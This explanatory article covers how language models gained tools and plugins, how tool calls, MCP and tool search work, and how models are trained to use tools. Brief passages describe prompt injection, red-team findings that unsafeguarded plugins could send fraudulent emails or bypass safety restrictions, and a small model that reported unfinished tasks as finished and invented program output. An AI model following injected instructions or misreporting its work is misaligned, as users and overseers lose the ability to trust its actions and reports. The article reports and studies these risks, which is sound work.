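# Tool use and plugin interfaces as drivers of capability growth in deployed language models

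## What are tools and plugins, and how did language models come to have them?

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens (units of text, often words or parts of words), computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Tool use means connecting a language model to other software, so that some of the text it produces triggers a web search, a calculation or a restaurant booking.

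A language model on its own can draw on only two sources of information. One is its training on a huge body of text, which ends before the model is released. The other is its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, which has to hold the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The model has no access to events after its training, a company's files or a person's calendar unless someone puts that information in the context window. It also can't act on anything. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that all language models can do "out-of-the-box is emit text". Another process has to carry out any useful instructions in that text.

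Exact calculation is a less obvious gap. Training pushes a model towards plausible continuations, and a wrong number can look as plausible as the right one. In January 2023, Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the calculation service Wolfram|Alpha, asked ChatGPT how far Tokyo is from Chicago and got a wrong answer. ChatGPT also made up plausible figures for livestock populations. Wolfram repeated the questions in March, after engineers had connected ChatGPT to his service, and got the right answers, as he reports in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*. He chose the examples and had a product to promote, and he warned readers that their results might be better or worse. Models have also become far better at mathematics since then, so the case illustrates the kind of gap but is weak evidence of its present size.

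### One request, with and without tools

Suppose someone wants to book a table for four on Friday evening at a cheap restaurant with vegetarian food. A model without tools can list restaurants that appeared in its training text, though some may have closed. It cannot check which ones have a free table. It can draft an email to the restaurant, but the user has to send it.

In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, ChatGPT gained access to the booking services OpenTable, Resy and Yelp. The user gives the place, time, party size and any preferences, the reply shows available tables, and the user selects one to book it. The model still only reads and writes text. In outline, it writes which service to query and with what details, other software runs the query, and the result goes into the context window, where the model reads it like any other text.

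A tool is a function outside the model that software runs at the model's request, such as a search for free tables at a restaurant. A tool call is the structured text in which the model names the tool and gives its arguments, such as the date and the number of guests. The scaffold, which many writers call the "harness", is the software around the model that supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and runs its loop of actions. A plugin is a tool or set of tools that a third party packages and offers to a deployed model.

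An agent is a model in a scaffold that acts repeatedly, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman described a colleague who was organising an event and needed to know what the guests could eat. The agent searches the organiser's mailbox for the people attending, finds that some have already mentioned their dietary restrictions, and drafts emails to the others. Depending on the set-up, it may then ask for permission to send the emails or send them itself, and if its connection to the mailbox does not allow sending, it stops at the drafts. The same model can therefore have quite different effects under different permissions.

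### The first plugins

Researchers were connecting language models to outside software before plugins existed. WebGPT, which OpenAI presented in December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching and reading the web through a text-only browser. OpenAI later named it as a forerunner of plugins, along with the research systems GopherCite, BlenderBot 2 and LaMDA from other laboratories. In February 2023, researchers at Meta released Toolformer, a model that had learned when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar, largely from examples it generated itself.

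OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, at first for a small group of users and developers. Twelve organisations built the first ones, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Wolfram. OpenAI ran two more itself, a web browser and a code interpreter that let the model write and run Python programs. It also published the code for a plugin that searches a user's files, notes and emails. The company compared plugins to "eyes and ears" for language models, but acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect.

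To connect two programs, a developer normally studies both interfaces and writes "glue code" between them. Axios' *AI changes the software-making game* explained that a developer making a ChatGPT plugin instead described the service in English, and the model used the description to work out when and how to call it. The software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, who had built many plugin systems, thought this might be the craziest and most impressive approach in computing. The method was also unreliable. Wolfram's team used capital letters to tell ChatGPT never to use a certain style of variable name, but Wolfram reported that it sometimes did so anyway.

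OpenAI expected plugins to let models cite current sources that users could check, consult private data with permission, and book flights or order food. It pointed to its own working paper, which found that models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them. In the same post, OpenAI warned that a plugin might take harmful or unintended actions or help people defraud others, and that each new use opened a new area in which a mistaken or misaligned action could do damage. Testers whom OpenAI had asked to attack the system before release found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions, misuse the information they received and carry out prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user.

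The safeguards mostly made the tools weaker. The browser could fetch pages but could not submit forms. The code interpreter ran in an isolated environment with no internet connection. OpenAI admitted that this restriction made the interpreter less useful but thought it was the right place to start.

### Why the plugin store closed

On 12 May 2023 OpenAI began giving all paying subscribers access to plugins and a store for finding them. Within a month Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in an interview that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning that they did not meet a need many people had. The interview later disappeared from the web, at OpenAI's request according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*.

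In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Matt Rickard gave two possible explanations for why plugins had not caught on. The technology may have been too weak, since GPT-4, the best model at the time, picked the wrong plugin or failed to chain several calls reliably. Or the idea itself may have been wrong, because people wanted ChatGPT inside the apps they already used rather than access to those apps through ChatGPT. Rickard added that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that he used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not kept using any third-party plugin.

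In November 2023, OpenAI introduced the replacement for plugins, GPTs, which were custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build from instructions, reference material and connections to outside services, without writing code. OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen the same day and in December urged plugin developers to convert their work. The GPT Store opened in January 2024. New plugin conversations ended on 19 March and existing ones on 9 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI said it ended plugins because GPTs were popular, and that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, in a statement quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. Several developers disagreed in posts collected by Gizmodo. Gizmodo also suspected a security motive, since researchers had shown that plugins could expose a user's chat history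 or let someone run code on the user's machine, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

In 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz more bluntly that plugins "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready". He said the model could have only about three connections open before it began to forget, and that the context window held perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The mechanism is credible because ChatGPT placed the documentation of every enabled plugin in the window, where it competed for space with the conversation. In the spring of 2023, the standard developer version of GPT-3.5 had a window of about 4,000 tokens, though GPT-4 had twice that. The explanation also suits OpenAI, which has a successor to sell. The Decoder's *OpenAI cofounder envisions "almost no interface" future where nobody learns software anymore* recalled how confidently OpenAI had marketed plugins at the time.

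Weak models probably explain only part of the failure. Browsing and the code interpreter depended on models of the same generation, and OpenAI kept both when it closed the store. OpenAI did switch browsing off in July 2023, after finding that it could reproduce the full text of a web page on request, but restored it in September. A browser or an interpreter is useful for a very wide range of tasks, whereas a grocery plugin has to be better than the grocer's own website.

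### Function calling and a common standard

Meanwhile, in June 2023, OpenAI gave software developers a simpler interface that outlasted the store. This was function calling, a feature of the programming interface through which other companies use its models. A developer sends the model a description of one or more functions, and the model can reply with structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. As Willison (2023) explained, the developer's own code then runs the function and passes the result back, so the developer can check, alter or refuse each request. The model still has to produce good requests, and OpenAI reported in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that the GPT-4 version it released that month was significantly better at this.

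With function calling, each developer still had to build every connection separately. An AI company that wanted its assistant to read Google Drive, Slack and a customer database needed three pieces of custom software, and a rival company needed three of its own. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced an open standard to address this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The owner of a data source or service sets up a server that offers it in a fixed form, and any AI application that follows the standard can connect. Anthropic released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

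OpenAI had predicted in its plugin announcement that open standards would emerge, and was working on an early attempt. The standard that prevailed was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from its competitor Anthropic. Within a year ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted MCP, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the core of the Linux operating system and other shared software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with support from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. The protocol's existing maintainers continued to run it. The foundation has since announced 97 more members.

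### Plugins return, and agents reach consumers

OpenAI kept changing how it packaged tools. In October 2025 it introduced "apps", third-party services with interactive displays inside the conversation, in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). Two months later, with *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), it let developers submit their own apps for a public directory. In July 2026 a Plugin Directory replaced the app directory. OpenAI is now retiring GPTs in favour of plugins, less than three years after it withdrew its earlier plugins to make room for GPTs. For most of the large business customers affected, GPTs are due to end on 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

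The meaning of "plugin" has changed somewhat since 2023. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as a bundle that may contain connected apps, templates for setting them up, and "skills", which are written instructions for a kind of task. Some plugins contain only skills and connect to no outside service, so they are closer to manuals than to tools.

Consumer products in 2026 went well beyond single tool calls. ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, appeared in July. By late August it could use some websites where the user has an account, for example to book an appointment at a motor vehicle office or fill in passport renewal forms. It asks for confirmation before completing a reservation or payment. On 29 September OpenAI presented Dots, personal agents that keep working when nobody has given them a task. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, in The Indian Express, reported that each Dot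 has its own cloud computer, a browser and plugins that reach more than 4,000 apps, and that Dots stumbled a few times on stage. A Dot without an assigned task can read connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything in them. Meta's rival agent, Muse, was already at the top of the free-app charts in the United States and Canada. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, describes an agent that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

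Three and a half years earlier, ChatGPT's browser could not submit a form. The models also improved greatly over that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the tools. How much do tools extend what a given model can do? When a developer connects a service by describing it in English, or a user has an agent combine several services in one request, is that a general way of programming or only a convenient way to use programs that other people have written? If a new tool can make a released model more capable, how does that affect the pace of progress? And how does it affect people's ability to judge whether a system is safe before releasing it, and to oversee it while it acts?

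## What happens, step by step, when a model calls a tool?

Before the model reads a request, the scaffold puts a short description of each available tool into the context window. A description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. Suppose a developer wants a model to find free restaurant tables. In slightly simplified JSON, a common text format for data, the description might be:

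```json
{
  "name": "find_tables",
  "description": "Find free restaurant tables. Does not book them.",
  "parameters": {
    "city": "text",
    "date": "text, as YYYY-MM-DD",
    "time": "text, 24-hour clock",
    "party_size": "whole number",
    "diet": "text, optional"
  }
}
```

The tool's description goes into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context, in a syntax the model learned in training. The description takes up space in the context window, and the developer pays for it as input, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*. The model never receives the tool's code.

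A user now asks for a table for four in Leeds on Friday evening, somewhere with vegetarian food. The model generates tokens as it always does, but this time they form a tool call, which reaches the developer's software like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "find_tables",
  "arguments": {
    "city": "Leeds",
    "date": "2026-12-11",
    "time": "19:00",
    "party_size": 4,
    "diet": "vegetarian"
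  }
}
```

So far the model has only produced text, and nobody has contacted a restaurant. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it plainly: "The model never runs anything on its own." The response carries a label showing that the model stopped in order to use a tool. The scaffold reads the name and arguments, checks them and runs the matching function, which queries the booking service. It then packages the answer with the same identifier, so that the model can match results to calls when it has made several at once:

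```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "result": [
    {"restaurant": "A", "time": "19:15", "price": "low"},
    {"restaurant": "B", "time": "20:00", "price": "medium"}
  ]
}
```

In the loop that Anthropic describes, the scaffold now sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result. The model may then list the two restaurants for the user or write another call, perhaps to a second tool that makes the booking. As long as each response ends in a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and sends the result back. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer, refuses to go on or reaches a token limit.

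Some tools run on the AI company's computers instead of the developer's. Anthropic runs web search this way, and the model may search several times before the developer's software receives anything. The company caps the number of rounds, and if the model reaches the cap, the developer can send the unfinished conversation back so the model can continue.

### What can go wrong in a call

OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces every call to fit the tool's description, so that a party size, for example, has to be a whole number. But a call that fits the description can still contain wrong values. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude may fill in New York. Anthropic's larger Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to ask for the missing place.

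Descriptions also leave conventions unstated. A field for a due date may not show whether the service expects "Nov 6, 2024" or "2024-11-06". *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that adding a few sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal testing. OpenAI advises developers to ask whether an intern could use the function correctly from the description alone. It also tells them not to make the model fill in anything their software already has, such as the number of the order a customer has just selected.

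When a call fails, the scaffold can return the error message as the result. Claude will then usually try two or three corrected calls before apologising to the user, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The developer can require the model to call a tool, forbid calls, or allow only some of the tools on the list.

### Functions, code and screens

The restaurant tool is a narrow function. Its developer chose the one operation it performs, and the model only fills in the fields. Such calls take little compute and are easy to check, but the model can do only what the developer provided for.

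A code interpreter or a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands, accepts a whole program or command as its argument. One such tool can do many different tasks, from renaming files to analysing a year of sales figures. Its limits depend mainly on which files the environment contains, which programs it can run and whether it has an internet connection. A scaffold can easily check that a party size is a number, but predicting what an arbitrary program will do is much harder. A program the model writes can also call other tools, so the model doesn't have to handle every intermediate result.

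In the third kind of interface, the model works from screenshots. The scaffold sends a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the scaffold performs the action and sends the next screenshot. This works with software made for people, including services that have no API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work by screenshot, mouse and keyboard, compared with 72.4% for humans.

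Working through the screen still uses many tokens and breaks easily. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that one screenshot uses roughly 2,000 tokens and note that coordinates stop working when the layout changes. They tested two versions of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 309 desktop tasks, first with screen control alone and then with 120 narrow tools as well. No tool applied to 79 of the tasks, so the screen remained necessary for about a quarter of them.

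The extra tools helped only one of the two versions. The success rate of the version that writes out its reasoning before acting rose from 30.5% to 34.5%, while the other version's rate fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. The version without written reasoning left useful tools unused, made up tool names and often reported unfinished tasks as finished. Even the reasoning version called a tool in only 55 of the 309 tasks. Both versions are far smaller than the models behind the leading commercial assistants, so the percentages may not apply to those models. The results do show that new tools can make a system worse if the model is bad at choosing when to use them.

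Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots now combine the three kinds.

### How MCP connects tools to applications

The tool-call cycle works the same way whoever wrote the tool. MCP standardises how an AI application, called the host, finds and runs tools that other people supply. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives Claude Desktop and the programming editor Cursor as examples of hosts. The host holds the conversation, works with the model and enforces the user's permissions. A server is a program that offers a service's data and functions, either on the user's machine or over the internet. The host communicates with each server through a separate client, which is a component of the host. A host connected to Slack and Google Drive therefore runs two clients.

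If a booking company offered its restaurant search through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client would first request a list of the server's tools. The host would put the search tool's description into the model's context. When the model wrote a call, the client would send it to the server, which would run the search and return the result. The MCP documentation states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The booking company would receive the date and the party size, but not the messages in which the user discussed whom to invite.

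Besides tools, a server can offer resources and prompts. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of a related protocol, describes resources as read-only data that supplies context, such as a restaurant's menu, and prompts as reusable templates for working with the model.

A shared standard is useful largely because it reduces the number of connectors developers have to build. If M applications each need a custom connection to N services, developers have to build M × N connectors. With a standard, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, for a total of M + N implementations. For two applications and three services, that means five pieces of software instead of six, but the saving grows quickly as more applications and services are added. By July 2026, Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing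 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). If Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each needed a custom connector to 950 services, developers would have to write 3,800 connectors, compared with 954 implementations under the standard.

OpenAI's 2023 plugins had already standardised how developers describe a tool, but they tied developers to one company's models, as *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) notes. With MCP, a service's owner can publish one server that works with every compatible assistant, including those whose models were finished long before the server existed. MCP requires no review of servers, which *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) counts as a loss for security because the plugin store had provided a central check.

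Counting connectors overstates how much labour the protocol saves, because each service still has its own rules about who may see what. The protocol's maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

### What changed in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the maintainers released the fifth version of the specification. Its biggest change was to remove sessions. Under the previous version, client and server began with a handshake, in which they exchanged their protocol versions and supported features. The server could then issue a session number, which the client attached to every later request so that the server could link it to earlier ones. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was compulsory but the session number was optional.

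This arrangement suited a server on one person's computer. But a large company runs many copies of a server and spreads requests among them. If one copy held a session in its memory, the company had to keep sending that session's client back to the same copy or build a store that all the copies could use. Google had this problem when it deployed MCP servers across its cloud, and it helped lead the redesign.

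The final specification of the Model Context Protocol removes the handshake and the session number, according to the accompanying *Key Changes* (2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Clients can optionally send a discovery request to get a server's features in advance, and all servers must support this request.

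Many tasks still need to keep information from one call to the next. A booking server might hold a table for ten minutes while the user decides. Under the new rules, it would return a reference such as "hold_482", and the model would pass it to the booking tool as an ordinary argument. The maintainers report that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the reference and pass it from one tool to another.

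The revision also changed what happens when a tool needs input from the user partway through, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. Previously the server had to keep a connection open while it waited. Now it replies that it requires input and lists its questions. The host asks the user, and the client resends the original call with the answers attached.

Several smaller changes affect the people who run these systems. Requests to servers over the web now include the tool's name in the header, so a company can route, count or block calls to a particular tool without reading the message body. If a response breaks off partway, the client can no longer resume it and has to send the request again. If that request was a payment, the server presumably needs its own way to recognise the duplicate. The specification also marks three older features for removal after at least twelve months, including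 sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model.

### When there are too many tools

MCP makes it easy to connect tools, but it does not determine how the host manages the model's context. The simplest method is to load every tool description at the start, which can take many tokens. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that five common servers, with 58 tools in total, used about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. That is more than ten times the entire context window of the standard GPT-3.5 when the first plugins were released. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives a similar figure for the full GitHub server alone. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) measured PayPal's larger catalogue at 70% of a 200,000-token window.

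| Set-up | Tools | Tokens used by descriptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 2 | about 2,000 | Anthropic |
| Slack | 11 | about 21,000 | Anthropic |
| GitHub | 35 | about 26,000 | Anthropic |
| GitHub, full server | 93 | about 55,000 | *Tool Attention Is All You Need* |
| PayPal's internal catalogue | over 2,000 | 140,200 | Saha and colleagues |

The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their descriptions use. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* puts a Slack server with 10 to 15 tools at about 2,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's figure for 11 tools. PayPal's descriptions average about 70 tokens each, while those in Anthropic's five-server example average more than 900. Shorter descriptions would reduce token use in some cases, but they give the model less information about each tool.

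Longer context windows reduce the problem but don't remove it. GPT-5.4 can take in up to a million tokens, so 55,000 is a small share, but the developer still pays for those 55,000. Prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier processing of identical opening text, lowers that price. But Saha and colleagues point out that the tool descriptions still occupy the window and the model still has to choose among all the tools.

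Tool search addresses both problems. The scaffold leaves most descriptions out of the context and gives the model a tool for searching the catalogue. To answer a question about the weather, the model might search for "weather". The search software compares the query with the tools' names and descriptions, and the full descriptions of the best matches go into the context. The model then calls one of those tools in the ordinary way. Anthropic's version returns up to five matches by default and can search up to 10,000 tools, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. PayPal built its own version from two ordinary MCP tools, one that searches for tools and one that runs them. Their descriptions include plain-English instructions to search first and never guess a tool's name.

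The published token savings range from about a third to 99%, partly because they measure different things. PayPal cut the tokens used by tool descriptions by 99%, from 140,200 to about 1,300. Anthropic counted everything in the context before work began and reported a drop from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Savings over whole tasks are smaller because the conversation and the tool results also use tokens. OpenAI ran 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected and found that tool search reduced total token use by 47%. Spring's *Smart Tool Selection* (2025) reported savings of 34% to 64% in preliminary tests with models from three companies.

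A shorter list can also help a model pick the right tool. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested small, older models and found that GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.2% of the time from 10 tools but 88.2% of the time from 100. In Anthropic's tests with large catalogues, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74%, and its successor Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. OpenAI's later test with GPT-5.4 found no difference in accuracy. The tests differed, but they suggest that better models cope better with long lists and benefit from tool search mainly through lower cost. Both companies still recommend keeping the list short. Anthropic says Claude's choices get worse at 30 to 50 tools, and OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20.

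Searching for a tool adds a step that can fail. In a catalogue of 121 tools, the search system in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) placed the right tool among its top three results 97.1% of the time. In the other cases, the model would have to search again or manage without the tool. Anthropic advises developers with fewer than ten tools to load all the descriptions at the start.

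## How do models learn to use tools?

A tool description gives a model the format of a call, but the model still has to decide when a call is worth making and what to do with the result. Developers can explain this in the prompt, train the model on examples, or let it practise with working tools and reward it for success.

### Instructions in the prompt

Prompting requires the fewest resources of any method because it leaves the model unchanged. Tool descriptions, perhaps with a few sample calls, are usually enough for the leading commercial models, whose makers have already trained them to call tools. Prompting can fail badly with other models.

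Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, offered a Python interpreter to several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, almost never called the interpreter, yet its accuracy fell from 66.0% without the tool to 58.0% with it. A version without the long reasoning averaged 1.38 calls per problem, and its accuracy fell further, from 51.3% to 39.5%. Merely offering the tool seems to have disrupted the models' reasoning.

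When the thinking model did call the interpreter, it tended to do so too late. On one counting problem, it reasoned in text to an answer of 75.625, which is impossible for a count. It then wrote a single program based on the same mistaken assumptions. The program hid the mistake by rounding the result down to 75, when the correct answer was 88.

### Training on examples: Toolformer

Developers can also train a model on text that contains tool calls. Early systems often needed people to write large numbers of examples. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model generate its own examples. They used GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), along with a large body of web text and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

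One passage stated that the Nile is about 6,853 kilometres long. The researchers prompted the model with a few human-written examples to add tool calls to the passage. Just before the number, the model proposed a call to the question-answering system to look up the Nile's length. The researchers' software ran the call, which returned "6,853 km", and then tested whether this result made the rest of the passage easier to predict.

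The test uses the model's loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually follows. Schick and colleagues averaged the loss over the next five tokens, giving the nearest ones the most weight. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss without the result, either with no call at all or with the call alone, whichever is lower. The software keeps the call only if

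L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool.

Suppose the loss for the Nile passage is 3.20 with no call, 3.00 with the call alone and 0.92 with the call and its result. L⁻ is then 3.00 and the difference is 2.08, so the call passes a threshold of 1.0. The three losses are illustrative, but 2.08 is the score the researchers reported for this call. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next tokens rose about eightfold. The comparison includes the call without its result because the question alone can hint at what comes next, and a call should pass only if the tool's answer helps.

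Most bad tool calls scored low. In a medical text mentioning "85 patients (23%)", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23, which scored −0.02. But a Wikipedia search prompted by the headline "Catch this fast train to success!" returned an article about a 1971 pop single and scored 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

The software inserted the surviving calls and their results into the original passages, and the researchers trained GPT-J on the new text as usual. The resulting model, Toolformer, solved 40.4% of the math word problems in the ASDiv benchmark. It solved 14.8% with tool calls disabled, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%. When the researchers repeated the training on smaller models, those below about 775 million parameters gained little from most of the tools.

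Toolformer's method produced few training examples for some tools. At a filtering threshold of 1.0, it yielded 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches but only 994 with calculations. It also generated each call independently, so the training text never showed one tool's output being used as another's input, and Toolformer could not chain calls. More fundamentally, the filter needs existing text in which the useful answer comes next. Such text can teach a model to look up the length of a river, but it helps little with repairing a program or booking a table, where what matters is whether the task succeeds.

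### Reinforcement learning with live tools

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. For example, in one training step, the training software might give the model the same mathematics problem several times (eight in Cheng and colleagues' set-up), with a Python interpreter as the tool. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The software runs any programs the model writes and returns their output, as a scaffold does in ordinary use. A checker then compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

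The software then converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better the attempt did than the others in its group. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

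The training update should cover only the tokens the model wrote. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each token's contribution to the update by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 otherwise. The interpreter's output stays in the context and influences what the model writes next, but a successful attempt doesn't reward the model for writing text that should come from the tool. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, note that Search-R1, an earlier system for training models to use a search engine, left retrieved text out of the update to keep training stable.

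Unlike Toolformer's training, reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain tool calls. The model can find a sequence that works by trial and error, and the reward reinforces it, so nobody has to write the sequence out.

### A recipe from 2026

Cheng and colleagues used both training on examples and reinforcement learning to teach tool-integrated reasoning, in which a model alternates between writing text and running tools. They trained the same Qwen3-30B-Thinking model that had not used the interpreter, and a smaller model with 4 billion parameters.

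The examples came from a stronger model, and its style mattered as much as its accuracy. Two candidate teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, did about equally well on competition problems, but the small model learned more from GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote short pieces of code that built on earlier results. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs and used the interpreter less. The small model also did better when the researchers picked training problems that the teacher solved much more often with the interpreter than without it.

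Training only on examples with tools damaged the small model's ability to work without them. Its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. In one case it wrote programs it had no way to run, made up their output and reasoned from it. It then repeated nearly the same line more than 1,500 times until it reached its token limit. Mixing in examples of text-only reasoning brought accuracy back to 49.0%.

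To decide when to switch to reinforcement learning, the researchers tried starting it after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples with the larger model. Only the run that started after 8 passes remained stable. After one pass, the model called the interpreter often but with little benefit, and reinforcement learning amplified this behavior. After 16, it had begun to copy the teacher's quirks. The final stage used 4,325 difficult problems and rewarded only correct answers, with no bonus for using the tool.

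| Test | Original model, no tools | Trained model, no tools | Trained model, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

Before training, using the interpreter lowered the model's BeyondAIME score by 8 points, but after training it raised the score by 11.5. The training also improved the model's reasoning without tools. On IMOAnswerBench, accuracy rose by 14.2 points in total, and 6.2 of those points remained when the researchers took the interpreter away. Comparing the first and last columns of the table without the middle one would therefore overstate the tool's contribution.

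### Is more tool use better?

Cheng and colleagues avoided a bonus for tool calls partly because a model might learn to earn it without using the tool well. Lin and Xu found another danger in experiments from August 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with Python, but it usually did most of its reasoning in text and ran code only near the end. They wanted it to start experimenting with code earlier.

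One attempt to encourage early code use added a small bonus to the reward of correct answers that used code early and subtracted a little from those that used it late. Training accuracy collapsed because of the step that converts rewards into advantages. Suppose four attempts are all correct, two with early code and two with late code, and their rewards are 1.05, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Subtracting the average of 1 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Two correct and two wrong answers with no bonus would have produced the same advantages, so the update punished a correct answer with late code as heavily as it would have punished a wrong answer.

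Lin and Xu's solution was to calculate the advantage from correctness alone and adjust it afterwards. For a correct attempt that uses code,

new advantage = A + clip(δ × (p − p̄) / L̄, −kA, kA)

Here A is the advantage from correctness, p is the position of the first code call, and p̄ and L̄ are the average position of that call and the average length of an attempt, taken over the correct attempts with code. δ, which is negative, sets how strongly training favours early code, and "clip" keeps the adjustment between −kA and kA. With A = 1, δ = −2, k = 0.7 and an average length of 8,000 tokens, a first call 1,000 tokens earlier than average raises the advantage to 1.25, and one 1,000 tokens later lowers it to 0.75. With these values the advantage cannot fall below 0.3, so training still favours the correct answer. If every attempt in the group is correct, A is zero and so is the adjustment.

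This version trained stably and led the model to call code earlier and more often, but accuracy did not change significantly. On AIME 2025, the first code call came about 1,000 tokens into the answer, down from about 4,000, and the average number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Lin and Xu inspected many answers by hand and found no pointless code written just to earn the bonus.

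The model ran code more than twice as often, which used more time and computing, but its answers did not measurably improve. This is a good reason not to treat more tool use as a goal in itself. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and a 30-problem contest, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed, and early experiments might help more on other kinds of task. Still, the number of tool calls is clearly a poor substitute for measuring whether the model solves the problem.

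Choosing the right tool may matter more. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on everyday office tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. Reinforcement learning cut the share of its calls that went to a general-purpose shell from 22.6% to 13.9%, as the model switched to tools built for each service. It also took slightly fewer steps per task.

### Do models work best in the scaffold they trained in?

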